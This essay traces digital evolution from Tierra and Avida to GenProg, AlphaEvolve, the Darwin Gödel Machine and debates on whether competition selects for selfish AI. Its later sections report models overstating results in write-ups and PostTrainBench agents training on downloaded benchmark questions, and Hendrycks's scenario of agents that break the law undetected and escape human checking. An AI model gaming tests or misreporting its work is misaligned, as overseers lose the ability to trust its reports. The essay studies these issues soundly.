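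The researchers seeded each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself but compute nothing. Performing one of the two simplest functions doubled a program's processing speed. Harder functions multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%). When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), and the drop could be chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average.

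Rewards for simpler functions work like the answers in Sewall Wright's game of twenty questions. They allow selection to favour a half-built program that is on the right track. Without them, selection cannot distinguish it from any other program that lacks EQU. Not every step has to be an improvement, though. In the population that the team traced in detail, EQU took 111 steps, of which 45 were improvements, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The last harmful step destroyed the ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

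Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features are supposed to arise from simpler ones that were already useful. This answer defends Darwin, as they intended, but in Avida the intermediate steps were useful only because people had decided to reward them.

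### Copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, mostly at Google, wanted to know whether one would appear without anyone writing it. They started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The simulator repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result, and separates them again. Either half can overwrite the other while it runs. There is no fitness function, and the number of programs never changes, so a program can spread only by overwriting others.

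In 40% of 1,000 runs, copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. It happened within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, so the copiers had seldom been there from the start. The team concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Two of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. The original team could detect a copier only once it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests each program directly. The soup produced its first copier after about 5 million programs on average, while generating programs at random took about 29 million. Random generation took only 450,000 when the researchers adjusted the odds so that half of the bytes were working instructions, and 94,000 when they added one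 more useful byte value. Gradual random mutation with the best-adjusted odds also outperformed the soup. Interaction between programs is therefore no better at finding a copier than random changes with well-chosen odds, though a copier still needs interaction to spread.

The choice of language matters even more. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier the 2024 team wrote filled 60 bytes, and in a variant of the language it took 25. When the researchers planted one of these copiers, it often took over, but soups that started out random stayed almost uniformly random after billions of executions. Copiers did arise in a simulation of the Z80, a real commercial processor, so the effect doesn't require an invented language, though it probably requires one that allows a very short copier. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026)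 adds that programs in the soup can rewrite one another but can't change the interpreter, the software that gives each byte its meaning.

### Core War again, with a language model

Mutation in all these worlds is blind. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) returned to Core War and used an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to make the mutations. They gave it a short manual for the game's language and told it to alter warriors in ways that might improve them. Their fitness function divides points at every moment among the warriors still running, so a warrior gains by surviving and by crashing the others.

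The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 that people had written. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the human-written ones, but each was a specialist that could beat or tie only about 28% of them on average. The researchers then ran the process in rounds, and each new warrior had to face the champions of earlier rounds. The paper is named after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against human-written warriors they had never met, and one of them beat about 80% of the human-written warriors.

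This is further from natural selection than Tierra was. A warrior may copy itself during a battle, but those copies do not become the next generation. The researchers' search program stores the good warriors, passes them to the LLM and selects which of the results to keep.

In all five cases people supplied the language, the simulated computer, and the real computer and electricity underneath. The rest varies:

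| World | First programs | Source of variation | What does the copying | What decides which programs spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreworld | Random code, or a planted copier | Copying errors | The programs | Competition for memory and energy |
| Tierra | A hand-written copier of 80 instructions | Bit flips and faulty execution, at rates Ray set | The programs | Competition for memory and processor time, plus the reaper |
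| Avida | A hand-written copier of 50 instructions | Copying errors, at rates the team set | The programs | Competition for space, with extra processor time for rewarded functions |
| Computational Life | Random bytes | Programs rewriting one another, with or without random mutation | The programs, once a copier exists | Success at overwriting others |
| Digital Red Queen | A warrior written by a person or an LLM | Edits by an LLM | The researchers' search program | A fitness function |

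### Whose assumptions?

Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist, did fieldwork among artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he argued that they had supplied not only the code for these worlds but also their own culture's ideas about competition, kinship and creation, and had then mistaken what they found there for nature. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, made a related argument about Tierra in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). The computer rearranges instructions, and in her view much of the impression of life comes from the story researchers tell about this process.

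Ray's papers give them plenty of examples. Ray calls a program that copies itself a "mother cell", its copy a "daughter" and the memory a "soup". He partly conceded the point when he wrote, "It seems that what we see is what we know." He had trained as an ecologist and saw ecology in Tierra, and he expected other kinds of biologist to see their own specialities.

The vocabulary doesn't seem to me the important part of the criticism.

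A 45-instruction program that can reproduce only near longer ones will rise and fall with their numbers, whether or not anyone calls it a parasite. The design of the world matters more than the label. Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution* that parasites appeared in Tierra because fairly specific features of the system, and of the way Ray wrote the ancestor, made them very easy for evolution to find. Ray let programs run one another's code, and he put the copying routine in a separate section that any program could call. This kind of parasite could not have existed if he had forbidden programs to run one another's code.

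*Digital Evolution* (O'Neill 2003) quotes the biologist Francisco Ayala putting the objection more bluntly: "Computers can give you only what you put in." The usual reply is that setting the rules of a world is different from choosing what happens in it. Ray told the Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that nothing beyond the ancestor was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry" of its universe, meaning the architecture of the simulated computer.

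Some of the results support him. In one Tierra run, programs lost the pattern marking their end. To find their length, they measured the distance from their beginning to a pattern in their middle and doubled it. Another program, found after 15 billion instructions, copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, which reduced the loop's overhead. Programmers call this unrolling the loop, but Ray thought a human was unlikely to have written it in such a muddled way. In Avida, the researchers wrote none of the first programs to perform EQU, which ranged from 49 to 356 instructions in length.

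The results also do not depend on every detail of the rules. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) tested many changes to Avida's language, running 200 populations of each version in each of seven environments. Most changes had no systematic effect, though two kinds helped substantially in most environments and some did harm.

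So Ayala's objection is wrong if it means that people put the particular programs in. But the critics are right that people decide which kinds of program are within reach, and sometimes their choices are decisive. When the researchers changed the table of rewards, the number of populations that evolved EQU fell from 23 in 50 to none.

### Does the novelty continue?

Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Whether any of these worlds could produce one depends on what counts as new. Taylor calls evolution open-ended if successful new variants keep appearing, and creative if organisms develop fundamentally new ways of sensing and acting on their surroundings. His examples include flight and the move from single cells to bodies. He admits that "fundamentally new" is hard to define precisely, but he judges that most systems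 like Tierra produce only "more-of-the-same" innovations, such as tighter code, and he doubts that even those continue indefinitely.

Ray's own figures show evolution levelling off in several ways. When selection favoured short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum length and stayed there however long the run continued. The minimum was 22 instructions in one run but 27 and 30 in others, so some populations got stuck before reaching the best design, the trap that Lanier described. When selection favoured no particular length, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for up to 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Their length then jumped to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw it settle into a much larger range.

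Mutation also limits how long programs can get. In two long runs, programs grew about tenfold while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, until hardly any copy was accurate and both populations died out. Longer programs would have needed more reliable copying, and only Ray could change the mutation rate.

The newer systems have not clearly broken this pattern. In Digital Red Queen, the warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents. Separate runs also drifted towards the same general-purpose behaviour, which they did not expect, although the code stayed as varied as before. The Z80 soups seem more active, with better copiers displacing earlier ones several times, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can arise.

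Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers arise when programs combine pieces that earlier copying had assembled. They blocked all but the simplest combinations, and copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly. The appearance of the first copier is therefore poor evidence that a soup can build complicated things out of simpler ones.

Lenski told O'Neill that his bacteria were still undergoing major changes after more than 30,000 generations in a constant environment, so a constant environment doesn't necessarily stop evolution. Bacteria may keep changing because they have a great deal of chemistry to work with, whereas an Avida program that already performs all nine rewarded functions can gain little except by copying itself more efficiently.

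Taylor's remedy is a world in which organisms can interact with their surroundings with few restrictions. Ray, however, kept Tierra inside a simulated computer, partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. Kumar and colleagues value Core War for the same isolation. But the isolation also rules out most of what Taylor means by creativity, since a Tierran program cannot evolve a use for a camera or a network when none of its 32 instructions can access one.

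## Evolving useful software, and who sets the test

A Tierran program could copy itself but was no use for anything else. Engineers who want evolution to produce useful programs have to specify what "useful" means, and they do so with a fitness function, a rule or test that scores each program. This method, genetic programming, is a loop:

1. The computer makes a population of programs, either at random or by altering an existing one.
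2. It runs each program and scores it with the fitness function.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with high scores.
4. It copies the parents, changing some copies at random (mutation) and mixing parts of others (crossover).
5. It goes back to step 2 with the new population, and stops when a program scores well enough or the budget runs out.

Friedberg's Learner was a crude forerunner, with two candidates for each instruction instead of a population of whole programs.

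Selection in this loop quickly spreads the programs that score best. In a tournament, a common way to choose parents, the computer draws two programs at random and copies the one with the higher score. In a population of 1,000, the best program wins every tournament it enters and gets about two copies in the next generation. Those two get about four, and if nothing better turns up, the program's descendants usually make up most of the population after ten or eleven generations. A program that scores well without doing what the engineer wanted can spread in the same way.

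### Koza's forecast and Yampolskiy's doubts

In 2010, John Koza, the computer scientist who did most to popularize genetic programming, forecast that in about fifty years programming computers by evolution would be "not merely possible but indeed prevalent". Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes this forecast beside a much gloomier paper, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper grew out of an April Fools' joke in which Yampolskiy announced on social media that Google was laying off its programmers because software would now evolve. Several journalists asked him for interviews. He looked for an explanation of why the idea was absurd, couldn't find one, and wrote the paper to provide it.

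Yampolskiy found a "complete absence of success in evolving nontrivial software from scratch" without human help. In his view, the results enthusiasts called "human-competitive" were all optimizations, not new software. Most of the field's progress came from faster computers searching more possibilities, which would also have improved a purely random search.

Yampolskiy rejected several explanations, such as poor fitness functions, because human programmers face similar obstacles and still write software. He took seriously the possibility that no path of small improvements leads to most software designs. He thought this would also count against the theory of evolution, since animals are solutions to problems too. That doesn't follow if Conrad was right about proteins, because small changes could then lead to an animal but not to an operating system. Yampolskiy also considered computing power.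 By one estimate he cited, simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The Tianhe-2 supercomputer could perform about 10¹⁷.

Koza's fifty years run until about 2060, but machines already write a great deal of software by another method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that most of the people he meets at leading AI labs now code entirely through AI systems (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). Those systems learned to program from text and code that people had written. Yampolskiy's finding still holds in its narrow form, because the successes of program evolution since then started from a working program, an LLM, or both, rather than from scratch.

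### GenProg

GenProg, a system for repairing bugs, started from working programs. It grew out of the 2009 work that provoked Regehr's offer of beer. In their 2010 essay *The Case for Software Evolution*, its developers Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer argued that programmers already evolve software by hand when they copy code, alter it slightly and combine it with other code. They hoped a computer could take over the process and "get the human out of the loop". Few programs come with an exact specification of correct behaviour, so they proposed using the program's tests instead. They acknowledged that tools could generate inputs for new tests but not the correct outputs, and that unless a program crashed, a computer often couldn't determine whether it had passed.

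GenProg needs a program's source code, some tests that the program passes, and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. It first estimates where the bug is by giving each statement a weight of 1 if it runs only in failing tests, 0.1 if it also runs in passing tests, and 0 if no test reaches it. GenProg picks statements according to these weights. It then deletes the chosen statement, replaces it with a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or inserts a copy of one in front of it.

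It never writes new code. The developers assumed that a program already contains the code needed to fix it. For example, if a programmer forgot a safety check in one place, the same check may well exist elsewhere in the program.

Each member of the population is a patch, or list of edits. To cross two patches, GenProg joins their lists and drops each edit with a probability of one half. The fitness function counts the tests that the patched program passes, giving double weight to those the original program failed. The search ends when a patch passes every test.

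In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that it repaired 55 of them, each taking an average of 96 minutes and costing $7.32 in rented computing. This looked remarkable for a method that had no information about what the code was for.

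Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT examined the patches. Their paper, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), reports correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. It also notes that 36 of the "bugs" were really deliberate changes to what the program did. Of the 414 patches GenProg's developers had reported, 304 gave wrong output on the tests meant to screen them, another 105 patches passed those tests but were still wrong, and 5 were correct.

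The 304 patches passed because the checks were weaker than they seemed. For libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, without examining the image. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it using the patched version of the language, so a patch could pass by crashing the script that was supposed to grade it.

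### A patch that deletes the feature

Of the 110 patches that produced the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it stop early.

An invented example shows how a deletion can get a perfect score. A shop gives 10% off orders above $100, but its programmer has typed 10 instead of 100:

```
price = total
if total > 10:
    price = total * 0.9
return price
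```

The shop has two tests. The program passes the first by charging $5 for a $5 order. It fails the second by charging $45 for an order that should cost $50. Nobody has written a test for an order large enough to earn the discount.

| Version | $5 order | $50 order | $200 order (no test) | Fitness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $5 | $45 (wrong) | $180 | 1 |
| Discount deleted | $5 | $50 | $200 (wrong) | 3 |
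| 10 changed to 100 | $5 | $50 | $180 | 3 |

GenProg gives one point for passing the first test and two for passing the second, which exposes the bug. Deleting the discount earns all three points, the same as the proper repair, even though it breaks the $200 order, which the original program got right. GenProg would also be much more likely to find the deletion, because it can delete the discount in one step but can't change a 10 to a 100 unless a suitable statement already exists elsewhere in the program.

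Some real patches did more damage than a lost discount. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

Better tests alone were not enough to fix GenProg's results. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty checks, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. When they added tests to catch those as well, GenProg produced no patches. GenProg was also limited by the edits it could make, since selection can't favour a repair that mutation never produces. Two of the MIT researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built another repair system whose possible edits included correct patches for 20 of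 the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches.

The fitness function also gave the search very little guidance. For most of the bugs, the unrepaired program failed only one test, so a patch could only fix that test or not. In Sewall Wright's game of twenty questions, this is like hearing "no" until the final guess. Qi and colleagues illustrated this with Kali, a program that only removes functionality. It found correct patches for 3 bugs, one more than GenProg.

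They recommended using more information than a set of tests contains. One system that did so, Prophet, learned what good repairs look like from a large collection of human repairs. It correctly repaired 14 of the 105 bugs.

### Language models as the source of mutations

LLMs take Prophet's approach much further, since they learn from enormous amounts of human code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve puts LLMs inside an evolutionary loop (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

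A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks a parent and a few other programs for inspiration from its database of earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. An LLM replies with edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program, scores it and stores it in the database. The 2025 version used two of Google's models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

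Blind mutation would need far more attempts. Even FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used small LLMs to evolve single functions, needed millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve needed thousands and could evolve whole files. Novikov's team also tested whether evolution contributed anything by giving the LLM the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse, and they were also worse when the team used only a small LLM, so both building on earlier successes and the quality of the mutations matter.

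AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices ordinarily takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than fifty other mathematical problems, beating the best known constructions on about a fifth and matching them on about three quarters.

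Google has used some of the evolved code. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another rule sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's LLM, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models produced the edits, so Gemini slightly sped up its own training.

AlphaEvolve avoided GenProg's problem largely because of how people chose and built the tests. In the matrix problem, the score is the number of multiplications a method uses, and a computer can check exactly whether the method is correct, so scoring well is almost the same as succeeding. Where a program could score well without succeeding, the engineers limited the damage. The job-assignment rule only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so even a bad rule can't send a job to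 a machine that lacks the memory for it. The engineers also tested the rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for another part of an LLM, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

In the paper's summary diagram, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". The later *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which it calls the fitness function. In the commercial version, the user also specifies the metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

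*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that defining the "what" took experts many months. They had to discover the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, and they often didn't know what they had left out until a result exploited the omission or otherwise turned out to be useless. People may also keep checking results after the search ends. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that computes a bound on how fast anyone can multiply very large matrices. The researchers then recalculated the best bound with exact fractions, in case rounding errors had made it look better than it was.

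AlphaEvolve can use a second LLM for part of the scoring. For example, the LLM can grade programs for simplicity if the user can't write a formula for it, but the user still decides that simplicity should count.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program it receives. A further step is for an evolving program to improve its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

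Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of an LLM and a body of Python code that determines how the LLM works, including its tools and the order in which it does things. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The experiment then went through 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
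2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On the tasks used from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and had started trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

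Zhang and colleagues tested two altered versions of the system. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never modified their successors, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as one of Avida's populations reached EQU through harmful mutations.

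The gains carried over to another benchmark and another LLM, so they did not come just from learning the test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer LLM, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original.

By current standards, 50% is low. Clark reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on SWE-bench in 2026, about as high as errors in the benchmark allow. Much of that rise presumably came from better underlying models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change. Its designers kept the LLM and the benchmarks fixed, and wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. They also ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

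### Is this still breeding?

The virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary theorist Eörs Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a warning. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. They think techniques like this one are "edging closer" to ecosystem scenarios.

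The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people set both benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria growing while exposed to an antibiotic, a comparison he credits to Claude.

Boudry is right about who sets the benchmarks, but the rule for entering the archive supports the other side more than he allows. An agent needs only to retain the ability to edit code, which it needs to produce offspring. That is closer to survival in nature than to a breeder's standard of quality. The benchmark scores then determine how often each agent reproduces, so whoever sets the benchmarks still acts as a breeder.

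Newer systems have loosened some of the other restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can even edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives machines more control over variation, but a system that can rewrite its method of improvement still needs a measure of improvement. Zhang and colleagues list evolving the tasks along with the agents as future work.

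### Software that grows on request

Other researchers have tried doing without a benchmark. In *AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software*, Cai, Zhang and Ren (2025) built a prototype that starts with no functions and adds them as its user makes requests. When a user asked for the weather in Beijing, the software had no function for this, so it wrote a program to fetch forecasts, tested it and stored it. It reused the program when the user asked about London.

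Nobody had written tests for these requests, so the prototype faced the difficulty that GenProg's developers had noticed in 2010. An LLM can invent inputs, but the prototype also needed a way to judge the outputs. Cai and colleagues had the LLM write several versions of each program and ran them all on the same inputs. Each version gets a penalty point for every other version that behaves differently on at least one input, and the version with the fewest points wins. If three of five versions always agree and the other two match no other version, the three get two points each and the other two get four each.

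This is von Neumann's majority vote, and it has the same weakness. Versions written by one LLM may all misread the request in the same way, and the vote would then select the mistake. The method worked in the four small cases the team tried, including an expense tracker and a file converter, but three authors judged the results themselves and had no benchmark to compare them with.

In this prototype, the user's requests direct the changes. Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, went further and let an agent come up with its own goals. They placed it in a simulated delivery world and gave it a written description of that world, a few basic commands and no goals. Whenever it perceived something its knowledge couldn't handle, an LLM proposed new goals and wrote code to pursue them. The agent kept what worked and discarded the rest. It found workable goals, but it had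 trouble retaining useful behaviour and became less reliable as the world grew more complicated. The researchers give no success rates, so it is hard to know how well this worked. They also built the world and wrote its description, which must have strongly suggested what goals were worth having.

### When the test is given and the idea is missing

Even with a good test, an AI system still has to produce something that passes it. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did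 better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents without internet access try to speed up the training of a small language model. The stronger models chose and ran their experiments much better than the weaker ones, but none produced a fundamentally new method. These results are for particular models and tasks, and the rapid rise in SWE-bench scores is a good reason not to treat them as permanent limits.

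Research questions without an automatic score are harder still. In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished AI research. The test was the judgment of the researchers who had originally worked on the questions, and nobody had a fitness function that could replace it. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A commentary on the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls this an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI progress depends on removing it.

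### How much of the test is still human work

People are doing less of the work around the test. Clark writes that programmers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code as well. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, published in The Decoder, describes one model carrying out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that, between major shifts in approach, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

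However, the percentage of decisions someone makes is a poor measure of whether they control selection. An AlphaEvolve user may make one decision, the choice of scoring function, but it determines which of the LLM's thousands of edits survive.

More capable models have not made the choice of test less important either. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve a partly trained model's benchmark scores. The best agent reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for human teams. Some agents raised their scores by downloading the benchmark's questions and training on them. GenProg's patches beat their tests by accident, since nothing in GenProg represented what the tests were for. These agents could read the instructions, but people still had to inspect what they had done to find out whether a high score reflected real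 improvement.

An LLM asked to write tests for the shop's discount would probably include a $200 order and so catch the patch that deleted the feature, which is an advance on GenProg. But whether the discount should start at $10 or $100 depends on what the shopkeeper wants, and the model has to get that from the shopkeeper, directly or through something a person wrote. As long as software is meant to be useful to people, at least that part of the test has to come from them, even if they do little of the checking themselves.

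## Whether AI could evolve without a human breeder

People set the tests in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but no one person or group sets the test for AI as a whole. Thousands of companies, armies and hobbyists decide which systems to buy, copy and imitate, and many of them compete with one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition already works as natural selection, and that it will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. The philosophers and biologists who have since taken up the question are largely responding to him.

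### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks argues that the AI industry meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems vary because armies, banks and teenagers want different things from them. Some spread further than others because people copy what works. In place of heredity he requires only "retention", meaning that each version resembles the one before it, which can happen without any system reproducing. A company meets this condition if it trains a new model from scratch but reuses an old model's design and data. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Browsers don't reproduce, but Chrome did so well that Microsoft abandoned Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

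By this standard most products evolve, and few people would dispute it. The more contentious claim is that selection will make AI selfish. A system is selfish, in his sense, if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no malice, but it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Suppose that some firms tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the laxer rule have more options, and they earn more when breaking the law is profitable and nobody would notice, so rival firms copy them. Meanwhile, after months without a visible error, firms stop checking the agents' work and let them manage bank accounts, hire staff and build their own successors. A generation might then last minutes, and the original designers'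 intentions would soon have little effect.

Hendrycks supports the generality of this with an equation named after the geneticist George Price. When copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in the average of a trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents have the lax rule (*z* = 1) and half the strict one (*z* = 0), and that in each round users make an average of 1.1 copies of each lax agent and one copy of each strict agent. The covariance is 0.025 and the average is 1.05, so the lax share rises from 50% to 52.4% after one round. After fifty rounds it exceeds 99%.

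But if courts and customers punish the lax agents, so that users make only 0.9 copies of each, then by the same equation the strict agents' share rises above 99% in fifty rounds. The equation holds for any population, so we can't use it alone to predict the direction of selection, which depends on who or what makes the copies, and why.

The equation also leaves open how much selection can achieve. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky answered that large cumulative effects need much more than copying and competition. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, traits and fitness must vary substantially, the two must correlate strongly over many generations, inheritance must be accurate,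 new variation must keep arising, and births must be frequent. Yudkowsky thought corporations do not meet these conditions and so have not evolved. Leading AI models probably do not meet them either, since each laboratory releases only a few a year, though prompts and customized versions are replaced much faster.

A single step of selection can still do damage. If a self-copying program has a built-in limit on its numbers and one copy loses the limit, that copy's descendants can take over without evolving anything complicated.

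### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Friederich, like his co-author, is a philosopher. They borrow an idea from Godfrey-Smith, who traced the three conditions to Lewontin. He later proposed thinking of evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Each axis of the space is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as:

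- how accurately copying preserves traits;
- how plentiful new variation is;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning how far small changes have small effects;
- how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics and not on luck.

Animals in the wild score high on all of these and are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Other populations are marginal cases. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but do not have clearly defined offspring. In these terms, Lanier's complaint about brittle software concerns one criterion, on which a population of brittle programs would score far below the animals.

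AI development is a marginal case of evolution in several ways. It is unclear where its mutations would come from, since computers copy files almost perfectly. Companies also borrow ideas from rivals, so AI lineages mix, whereas an animal inherits its genes from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. That seems doubtful, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as the two philosophers acknowledge, and this helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* uses the same fact to argue that AI evolution is more dangerous. A bacterium can pick up a resistance gene that evolved in a different lineage, and an LLM could likewise look for code that would help it survive and add that code to itself.

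Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers have some understanding of what a change to an AI system will do, and they decide which systems to release, so the two philosophers compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates, but dogs do. Breeders have practiced selection in Lewontin's sense by refusing to breed from dogs that bite, and this has made many dogs meek and obedient rather than selfish.

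The comparison exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition of evolution, which covers breeding, to show that AI evolves, but then predicts selfishness from what evolution does to wild animals. An appendix to his paper sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. The difference still matters a great deal for predicting how an animal will behave, such as whether it will bite.

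Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also do not assume that firms will always choose well. They argue only that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures revealed after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

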